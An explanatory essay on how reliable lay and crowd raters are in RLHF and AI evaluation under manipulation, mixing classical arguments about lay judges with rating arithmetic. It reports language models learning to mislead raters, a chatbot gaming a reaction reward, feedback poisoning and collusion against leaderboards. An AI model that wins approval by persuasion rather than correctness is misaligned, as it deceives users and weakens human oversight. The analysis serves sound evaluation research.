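# How reliable lay and crowd raters are when someone can manipulate what they see

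## How lay ratings are collected and where they can be manipulated

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use human ratings to train systems towards outputs that people prefer and to compare finished systems. A rating can be a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply, a choice between two answers or a score from 1 to 7. Many raters are lay raters, who judge an output without expert knowledge of its subject. Whether someone is a lay rater depends on the task, so a literature teacher is an expert when rating a summary of a novel but a lay rater when rating a computer program.

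Ratings matter most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word from a vast body of text, and it picks up harmful and useless ways of writing along with good ones. Developers then correct it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce what human raters prefer. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method needs people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

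RLHF works as intended only if raters prefer the better outputs, and a manipulator can keep that from happening. A manipulator is any party, human or AI, that shapes what raters see or how their votes count, on purpose or as a result of training.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The process begins with a prompt, the question or instruction that a model has to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected ratings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI took most of the prompts from what customers had typed into a test page, and hired labellers wrote others. The model produced several outputs for each prompt, and a labeller ranked between four and nine of them. Ranking four outputs yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two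 outputs for the same prompt and a label recording which one the rater preferred.

A preference label only shows which of two outputs the rater preferred. Lambert notes that both can be wrong, and the preferred one merely less so. The label also doesn't record how strong the preference was. Numerical scores keep that information, but one rater's 5 can be another's 3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this trade-off alongside a newer option, in which an AI judge supplies the label.

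When several people rate the same item, developers need an aggregation rule, a method that turns many ratings into one verdict. OpenAI largely did without one for InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each, although the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure, used later by the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA threw out any item for which a rater considered neither answer valid. For each remaining item, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, and discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart. The rounded average of the three became the verdict.

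The verdicts then train a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings and can therefore score outputs that no person has read. If it gives outputs A and B the scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded labels as well as possible. The formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, has no term for the rater, so it treats everyone as having the same preferences. Real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) places this difficulty first among the method's statistical problems.

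In the last step, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. The raters' work was finished by then, and training rewarded any mistakes that the reward model had learned from them. For this reason, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Each of the last two is a proxy for the one before it and is easier to obtain.

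Ratings can also produce a ranking instead of a trained model. On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes before the site reveals the models' names. The site uses the same Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Companies may also test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately, so the votes can influence both which version a company releases and where it ranks publicly.

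### Who the raters are and why developers use them

Hired annotators rate for pay and usually follow written instructions. Anthropic, which develops Claude, stated in September 2026 that it uses workers from data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Some hired annotators are specialists. NVIDIA's project used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and it required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

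Ordinary users rate answers while using a product for their own purposes. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs up or down, even if that user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic also trains on conversations that users submit as feedback. Volunteers, such as Arena voters, come to compare models and bring their own questions.

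AI judges now supply part of the preference data, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. Developers can also check many answers in mathematics and programming automatically. Human ratings remain important where no such check exists, and Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story.

Cost is one reason to rely on lay raters. Good gold labels, the answers researchers treat as correct when they score raters, typically take experts with no time limit, often several per item. Wen and colleagues consider that too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. In practice, developers settle for individuals who have a few minutes per item. Even this is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, as a smaller one.

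Developers also want to know what ordinary people like, and experts are a poor guide to that. Based on their work at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that trained annotators apply the researchers' guidelines, while real users have their own goals and values. For similar reasons, Arena invites everyone to vote.

These motives lead to different ideas of what counts as a rater's mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, annotators who provide independent evidence, and annotators who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers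 let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Accepting a program that does not run is a mistake in any of these roles, but a rater who represents the public can prefer a warmer tone without being wrong.

### Three points of attack

A manipulator can change what the raters see, who the raters are, or how their ratings add up to a result.

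Someone can manipulate the output raters see, the evidence offered for it, the alternative shown beside it and the choice of prompt. A rater may honestly approve a wrong answer because it comes with a confident argument and well-chosen quotations. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Adding more raters of the same kind helps little if the same features mislead all of them.

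An attacker can manipulate the result through the raters without changing the outputs they see. Colluding raters, meaning raters or accounts that vote together to move the result, may see fair comparisons and vote against their own opinion. Who is in the pool matters a good deal even when nobody is cheating. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from existing data. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes show how sensitive the verdicts are to who is in the pool, but not which verdicts were correct.

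The aggregation rule is open to attack because it decides which ratings count and how much. NVIDIA's rule handles one careless rater well, because it drops a stray −3. But suppose that three of five raters share a mistake, or collude, and give an item a 2, while the other two correctly give it a −2. The average of all five is 0.4, which rounds to a tie. The rule instead keeps the three ratings that agree and discards the two correct ones as outliers, so the result is a clear 2. High agreement after such filtering is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. For leaderboards, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that voting on other models, or adding other models, can raise a chosen model's rank.

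Some manipulation is deliberate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can plant false facts in a model that learns from user feedback, and so change its answers to everyone else, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes.

Training can also produce manipulation that nobody planned, even when users react honestly. At Meta, Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicted whether a chatbot's answer would earn a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, and they trained the chatbot on this score along with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on Love received 28% more of these reactions than the baseline, but its automatic scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also made the model repeatedly end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts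 at the end of a pleasant conversation, which probably explains why farewells scored well.

A company can ban an account that votes dishonestly, but when honest ratings reward a fault, it has to change what it rewards or find another way to check the outputs. Meta's researchers changed what they rewarded by giving Love a lighter weight, which they judged the better balance. That version still gained 9.7% more reactions than the baseline and reduced helpfulness less than the heavier weight did.

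### False positives and the approval rate

A wrong answer that looks right is harder to spot than an obvious flaw such as a repeated farewell. The usual measure of the damage is the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right.

Suppose raters judge 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong, and accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 16% of what they approve is wrong. Now suppose the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, and raters accept 65% of them. Wen and colleagues measured a similar rise in the false positive rate in one of their tests, from 41.0% to 65.1%.

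| | False positive rate 40% | False positive rate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers approved | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers approved | 12 | 19.5 |
| All answers approved | 75 | 82.5 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 16% | 24% |

Approval has risen by 7.5 points, but no answer has improved. A user who relies on the raters' approval is worse off than before, because almost a quarter of the approved answers are now wrong.

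A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether a model has become more accurate or just more persuasive, because either change can produce the same rate. If the model had instead raised its number of right answers from 70 to 85, and the raters had still accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they would have approved 76.5 right answers and 6 wrong ones, again a total of 82.5.

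The missing information is how often raters accept right and wrong answers. Statisticians have long used a correction of this kind to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. The arithmetic is the same for people:

true accuracy = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (share of right answers accepted − false positive rate)

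Both error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with gold labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The sample has to come from the newly trained model. A developer who measured the raters only before training would use the old false positive rate of 40% and get (82.5 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 85% accuracy. The new rate of 65% gives (82.5 − 65) / (90 − 65), which is the true 70%. Someone therefore has to determine the right answers for a sample of the new model's outputs, which brings back part of the expert cost that lay rating was supposed to save.

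The correction also becomes less precise as wrong answers become more convincing. With a false positive rate of 40%, a one-point error in the approval rate shifts the accuracy estimate by two points, and with a rate of 65% it shifts the estimate by four. If raters accepted wrong answers as often as right ones, the formula would divide by zero, and the approval rate would not indicate accuracy.

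## The historical argument against lay judges, and the replies

People worried about lay judges long before AI existed. In Athens in the fourth century BC, large juries and assemblies of ordinary citizens decided trials and public policy after hearing speakers compete for their votes. Plato argued that such audiences reward the wrong speakers. His student Aristotle partly defended them, and philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have continued the dispute since.

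### Plato's doctor and cook

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue about persuasion, Socrates imagines a doctor and a cook competing before children, or adults as foolish as children, over which of them understands healthy food. He says "the doctor would starve to death" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), because the cook offers whatever is most pleasant at the moment and pretends that it is also the healthiest.

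Later in the dialogue, Plato puts the doctor on trial before a jury of children, with the cook as accuser. The cook tells them that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, while the cook has given them plenty of nice things. The cook barely needs to lie, because he can pick facts whose importance the children can't judge. If the doctor truthfully answers that he did it all for their health, Plato expects only a loud outcry. Socrates predicts that he would fare the same way in an Athenian court, and by the time Plato wrote this, an Athenian jury had already condemned Socrates to death.

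Plato's *Republic* contains two more comparisons. In one, a ship's master is bigger and stronger than everyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors have never studied navigation either, and they fight over who gets to steer. Some of them drug the master or get him drunk, and take over. They praise anyone who is good at winning the master over as a fine navigator, and they dismiss the real pilot, who studies the seasons, winds and stars, as a useless star-gazer. The master, who stands for the Athenian people, is the judge in this comparison, and the sailors manipulate him directly.

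In the other, a man looks after a large, strong animal and learns over time what calms it and what enrages it. He calls this knowledge wisdom. He calls whatever pleases the animal good and whatever annoys it bad, because he has no other standard. The keeper is sincere. He has learned from the animal's reactions, much as a language model trained on ratings learns from approval.

Together, these passages support an argument with four premises:

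1. Lay judges cannot tell what benefits them from what pleases them.
2. What benefits them and what pleases them sometimes differ.
3. When the two differ, lay judges reward the competitor who pleases them.
4. Competitors who go unrewarded either give up or learn to please.

The conclusion is that people who win competitions before lay judges are good at pleasing the judges, and that winning is poor evidence that they help them. "Pleasing" can cover any quality that judges notice and reward, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout.

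Plato ensures that the judges are ignorant by putting children on the jury, but he does not show that adults are as helpless. The children also have to decide before they find out whose food makes them ill, while adults can often see the results before deciding.

### Aristotle on crowds and users

In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle replies that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast with many contributors can be better than a dinner one person pays for. When a crowd judges music or poetry, some people understand one part and some another, and together they understand the whole. On this view, a group can be knowledgeable even if each of its members is ignorant.

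Aristotle's reply depends on the judges knowing different things. Twelve readers who each notice a different flaw in an essay can pool what they noticed and find twelve flaws, but if they all rely on the same misleading summary, they may find none. Condorcet's theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, makes a related idea precise. Aristotle doubted that the principle held for every group. He wanted ordinary citizens to elect officials and call them to account, but not to hold the highest offices individually.

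Aristotle also considers the objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient well. He answers in part that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. For such products, Aristotle thinks lay judges can recognise a benefit.

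The feast is an awkward example to use against Plato, because he asked which food is healthy, and a guest who can judge how dinner tastes may not know whether it is good for him. The house is a better example, but its owner finds out that the roof leaks by living there through a winter. A rater who has a few minutes for each answer is more like someone viewing the house once. A few minutes may be enough to judge whether an explanation is clear, but probably not whether a computer program will fail next month.

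### Lippmann's supplied facts and Mercier's reply

Sensible adults can end up in the same position as Plato's children if somebody else supplies their facts. *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922), describes an island where English, French and German people lived in 1914. A British mail steamer called once every sixty days. In mid-September the residents gathered on the quay to hear the verdict in a French murder trial, and learned instead that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. Until then they had kept treating each other as friends, which was reasonable given what they knew.

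Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, argued that citizens respond to a picture of the world that they get mostly from other people. On an island he described, that picture was wrong only because the ship that brought the news was slow. In politics, press agents shape the picture by choosing which facts reporters receive. Lippmann opened his book, *Public Opinion*, with Plato's image of prisoners chained in a cave, who see only shadows on a wall. Thinking harder about the shadows would not help them much. Lippmann had little faith in making every voter well informed, and he hoped independent experts would gather facts for decision-makers.

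Lippmann's version of the argument is harder to answer than Plato's because it doesn't depend on the judges being foolish. Judges who know that health and pleasure differ may still choose the cook over the doctor if the cook controls the medical records.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes the idea that those who supply the facts can easily sway people. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that humans evolved to be careful about what others tell them. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. If they find no grounds for trust, they tend to reject the message. As evidence, Mercier points to the poor record of mass persuasion. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, seems to have worked mainly where antisemitism was already strong, and most campaigning in American general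 elections changes few votes.

If Mercier is right, lay judges do not simply reward whoever pleases or impresses them, but they need something to check a message against. Voters have years of political opinions, while a lay rater looking at an unfamiliar proof may have no relevant beliefs, and an anonymous model has no reputation to consider. Raters are especially likely to accept a wrong answer that fits what they already believe.

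But people who reject surprising claims by default will also reject surprising truths, including the one the doctor in Plato's story needs the children to accept. In the terms of the previous section, a more suspicious rater has a lower false positive rate but may also accept fewer right answers. Suspicion improves the ratings only if it increases the rejection of wrong answers more than the rejection of right ones.

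### Whom to trust when experts disagree

A rater who cannot judge an answer could defer to someone who can. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that even scientists do this constantly. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He argued that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having or even understanding the expert's reasons. He concluded that rational laypeople should usually defer to experts rather than make up their own minds.

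Hardwig agrees with Plato that laypeople cannot judge the subject matter, but he avoids Plato's conclusion by asking them to judge the expert instead. He admits that this is also difficult, since laypeople can unmask only the more obvious quacks. They may refuse to defer if they have reason to think that an expert is biased or lying, but when honest experts disagree, they have no rational way to choose between them. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, is less pessimistic about the layperson's position and rejects Hardwig's claim that reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says.

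Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rival experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two rivals (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A manipulator can fake some of these far more easily than others.

Arguments are the easiest kind of evidence to fake. A novice usually cannot check an expert's technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of expertise and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A language model can produce a fluent rebuttal to almost anything, so the number of rebuttals is a weak clue when a model is arguing. Researchers who propose debates between AI systems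 before lay judges hope that the opposing system will expose bad rebuttals.

Agreement among experts is also cheap to fake, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why numbers alone can mislead. Suppose that a novice considers a claim as likely to be true as false, and that each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 80/40, or 2, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. A second endorsement multiplies the odds by

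P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

If the second expert investigates independently, this ratio is 2 again, and the probability rises to 80%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 67%. The same is true if the second expert repeats the first only 40% of the time, as long as this happens equally often with true and false claims.

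Ten independent endorsements would justify 99.9% confidence. One endorsement and nine copies of it justify only 67%, so somebody who controls nine extra accounts can make a novice far too confident. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions has exceptions, since followers who chose their leader carefully provide some evidence that the leader is worth following. This exception doesn't apply to accounts run by one person, because they provide no such evidence.

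Credentials are somewhat harder to forge, because a novice can ask the university or licensing body whether they are real. But a real credential may not show expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's finding that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many qualifications. Appraisals by other experts raise the problem of independence again, because the appraisers may share teachers, funders or prejudices.

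A manipulator can hide a financial interest by concealing who is paying. Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whom Goldman cites, compared published studies of new cancer drugs by source of funding. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, but in only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The comparison does not show which conclusions were correct, but novices who know about the funding have good reason to take extra care. Goldman thinks a bias common to a whole field is harder for novices to detect, because there may be no unbiased expert to compare the others with.

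Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, people who cannot diagnose a broken air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

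Even a track record can be misleading. A swindler could send ten yes-or-no forecasts to 1,024 people, giving each person a different combination of answers, and one of them would receive ten correct forecasts. Goldman points out that many questions for experts have far more than two possible answers, so the trick would need far more recipients. With a hundred possible answers to each question, even three correct forecasts would take a million recipients. Hiding the failures is easier, so novices need the whole record, not just the successes. A complete and genuine record still shows only that an adviser has been right before, and an adviser could answer checkable questions honestly for years and then lie about one that nobody can check.

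### Juries and the rules that protect them

Courts offer some evidence on how lay judges compare with professionals. In the 1950s, the lawyer Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel asked American judges to complete questionnaires about their jury trials. *The Hung Jury*, a later review of this work, puts the number of criminal trials at 3,576. For each one, the judge described the case and reported both the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge would have given. Kalven and Zeisel published the results in *The American Jury* (1966):

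| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, according to *Jury Decision Making*. *Jury Research in America* gives 75% because it counts hung juries, which reach no verdict, as a separate outcome, while the table that gives 78% splits them evenly between acquittal and conviction. Almost 50 years later, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues found essentially the same rate of agreement in a new set of cases, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*.

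In most of the disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues concluded that judges need less evidence to convict. Kalven and Zeisel explained many disagreements by different views of what counts as reasonable doubt and by jurors' feelings about the defendant. Neither explanation implies that jurors misunderstood the facts. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, and as often in difficult cases as in easy ones. If complicated evidence had confused jurors, they should have agreed with judges less often in the difficult cases.

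These results are evidence against the idea that lay judges are as helpless as children, but the 78% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table, judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and juries convicted 67%. Verdicts chosen at random in those proportions would agree 61% of the time. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calls the agreement only modest.

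Agreement is also different from accuracy. If every case has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the 22% of trials where they disagreed, so their average error rate must have been at least 11%. Any mistakes they shared would make it higher, and Kalven and Zeisel's comparison could not detect those. Judge and jury heard the same witnesses, so if a laboratory had concealed a failed test, both might have convicted an innocent person, and the questionnaire would have recorded agreement. We can learn something from the study about how well jurors use evidence, but very little about how they cope when someone has tampered with it.

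Courts also control what jurors hear. American judges decide whether to admit expert testimony, and Goldman notes that they do so on the assumption that any expert a jury hears is likely to influence it. From 1923, the governing test was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Judges now also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how often it produces errors. No single criterion is decisive. When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges excluded the families' experts, so no jury heard them.

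Rules like these try to keep bad experts away from the jury instead of relying on jurors to see through them, so an expert can no longer win just by pleasing the jury. A judge can ask for a method's error rate, a kind of track record that jurors have no opportunity to look up. A developer could do something similar for lay raters by first running a program's tests or checking an answer's quotations, and withholding whatever fails.

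But someone competent has to apply the filter. Trial judges are usually laypeople in science too, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried in *Daubert* that the ruling would require them to become amateur scientists. Judges who use peer review and general acceptance as tests are still relying on the opinions of other experts, who may all depend on the same source. A strict filter can also exclude a new method that is correct but not yet widely accepted. And a filter that caught all false testimony would still let through a misleading selection of true facts, such as the cook's list of everything unpleasant that the doctor had done.

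## When a majority of raters beats one rater, and when it does worse

Aristotle thought many ordinary people could judge better than a few excellent ones, but he did not say how many it would take or how much better they would be. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked this out for the simple case of a majority vote between two answers, only one of which is right.

### Condorcet's theorem

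Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes that voters err independently, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. If both assumptions hold, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

For an odd number of voters n, the formula adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half of them are right:

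P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If three raters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With nine such raters the figure is about 73%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

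A majority vote amplifies whatever tendency the individual raters have, including a tendency to be wrong. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same formula shows that the majority is right 27% of the time with nine raters and 2% of the time with 101.

A manipulator can make a majority vote much less accurate without fooling most of the raters. Lowering each rater's accuracy from 60% to 55% reduces a 101-person panel's accuracy from 98% to 84%, and lowering it to 51% reduces the panel's to 58%.

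The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses. It applies to questions such as whether a program runs or a quotation is genuine, but not to which tone raters like best.

### Misleading evidence that every rater sees

Suppose a manipulator tampers with a fifth of the items, for example by adding a persuasive but false explanation. Each rater is right only 40% of the time on those items and still 60% of the time on the rest. On any given item, the raters still err independently.

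| Number of raters | Right on untouched items | Right on manipulated items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises with the size of the panel, so a developer who tracks only that figure will conclude that hiring more raters worked. But the large panel is wrong on about 98% of the manipulated items, while a single rater is wrong on 60%. With these numbers, a majority is more accurate overall than one rater as long as fewer than half of the items are manipulated. The share of manipulated items can grow if a developer trains a model on the panel's verdicts.

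The overall figure can never exceed 80% here, however many raters the developer hires. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved the general result. They imagined an ideal reader, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth. Each juror agrees with this reader more often than not. As the jury grows, its majority almost always reaches the ideal reader's conclusion, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If q is that probability and M is the result of Condorcet's formula, then

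P(majority right) = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

The table uses q = 0.8. One of Dietrich and List's examples of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair blown to a crime scene by the wind. Asking another hundred jurors would not reveal how the hair got there.

In this model, jurors who are better at reading the evidence are wrong more often when the evidence is misleading. A juror who agrees with the ideal reader 90% of the time is right in only 10% of the misleading cases. Even a unanimous verdict from a million jurors has a 20% chance of being wrong if guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and the evidence misleads a fifth of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

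Some manipulation works only on hurried readers, so more time or training should help against it. An expert's own knowledge may also serve as evidence that the manipulator did not supply. Dietrich and List's limit applies when all raters depend on the same material and even a perfect reading of it leads to the wrong answer.

The same arithmetic applies to the false positive rates from the first section. If every wrong answer has a 40% chance of fooling each rater, a majority of nine independent raters accepts 27% of wrong answers. If training raises each rater's rate to 65%, as in the earlier example, the majority accepts 83%, so the panel goes from being more reliable than a single rater to less reliable. This assumes that all wrong answers are equally convincing. If 65% of them fooled everybody and the rest fooled nobody, a panel of any size would accept 65%, so we can't tell from an average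 false positive rate alone whether more raters would help.

Raters who are kept apart can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence or other influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of voters who have seen the same witness, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. It also explains why such influences are a problem for Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. These assumptions tend to conflict. Votes may be independent once we hold all the shared influences fixed, but some combinations of influences will be misleading, and under those the typical voter is probably wrong more than half the time.

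Adding raters who examine different evidence can help where adding readers of the same evidence cannot. Dietrich and List contrast the ordinary courtroom with a case in which each juror inspects the crime scene from a different position and finds a separate clue. To check an AI system's answer, one rater might run the code, another might look up the quotations, and a third might work from the original documents. The manipulator would then have to mislead all of them separately.

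### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Correlated errors, which are mistakes that raters tend to make together, weaken a panel even if no item misleads most of its members. A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. The formula comes from the variance of an average, in this case how much the panel's error rate varies from item to item. If v is the variance for one rater, the variance for n independent raters is v/n. Correlation raises it to v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. The effective number is the size of an independent panel with the same variance.

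For 100 raters with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 100/10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 raters it is 9.9, and it cannot exceed 10.

A correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors would be easy to miss. If two raters are each wrong on 40% of items, they are both wrong on 16% of items when their errors are independent and on 18.4% when the correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent raters.

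The effective number describes the spread of the votes, but calculating how often the majority is right also requires a model of how errors occur together. In the beta-binomial model, a common choice, each item has its own difficulty, and raters err independently at a rate set by that difficulty. If average accuracy is 60% and the correlation is 0.1, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 73% of the time, almost the same as for nine independent raters. Accuracy would stay below 74% however large the panel.

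Recent work shows how to measure the correlation, though it tested language models rather than people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge 1,000 items with gold labels, calculated the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 pairs of models, and put the average into the formula. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead collected several votes on each item from the same model, estimated the correlation from those votes, and used the beta-binomial model to predict the majority's accuracy. On one set of items, the prediction was typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for a prediction that assumed the votes were independent.

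Both methods need gold labels. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, suggest that another warning sign of correlation is a panel that splits less often than independent voters of the same accuracy would. Easy questions also produce agreement, so an investigator has to allow for difficulty before attributing agreement to correlation.

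Kohli also made a rough estimate for people. Each item had labels from 100 human annotators, and he simulated small panels by drawing ten of those labels per item. Across three sets of items, ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The simulation treated annotators as interchangeable, so it could not capture mistakes that particular groups share. The correlation he found comes from some items misleading more people than others, which can happen without any contact between annotators.

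### Colluding raters

Colluding raters can defeat a majority of honest and independent people. Suppose that n honest raters are each right with probability p, and that m colluding raters join them and always vote for the wrong answer. On average the right answer gets n × p votes, and the wrong answer gets n × (1 − p) + m. The wrong answer is ahead when

m > n × (2p − 1)

With 100 honest raters who are right 60% of the time, the threshold is 20, so 21 colluding raters are enough. Since the honest vote varies, 21 colluders do not win every time, and fewer than 21 can still do harm:

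| Colluding raters added to 100 honest ones | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 21 | 46% |
| 30 | 13% |

Difficult questions are the easiest to attack. If 100 honest raters are right 90% of the time, colluders need 81 votes to make the majority wrong, but if the honest raters are right only 55% of the time, they need only 11. An attacker can therefore use misleading evidence to lower honest accuracy from 60% to 55%, which nearly halves the number of colluding accounts needed.

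Recruiting more honest raters does make this attack harder, since doubling their number also doubles the number of colluders needed. With p at 60%, colluders have to make up more than a sixth of all voters. That share is hard to reach if every voter is a person under contract, but much easier if anyone can open another account.

It also matters who chooses what each person rates. If 5% of a large pool are colluding and the organiser draws 101 raters at random, about five of them will be colluders, far short of a majority. If raters choose their own items, the colluders can all rate the same one. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recommend inviting random users or hiring raters for this reason, and warn that systems in which people choose what to rate could be more vulnerable to coordinated attacks.

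### Lay panels compared with fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues tested how well lay panels judge real news. They used 207 articles supplied by Facebook, whose systems had picked them out as likely to be misleading, widely shared, or about politics or health. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles from their headlines and opening lines, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article and had up to 30 minutes for each.

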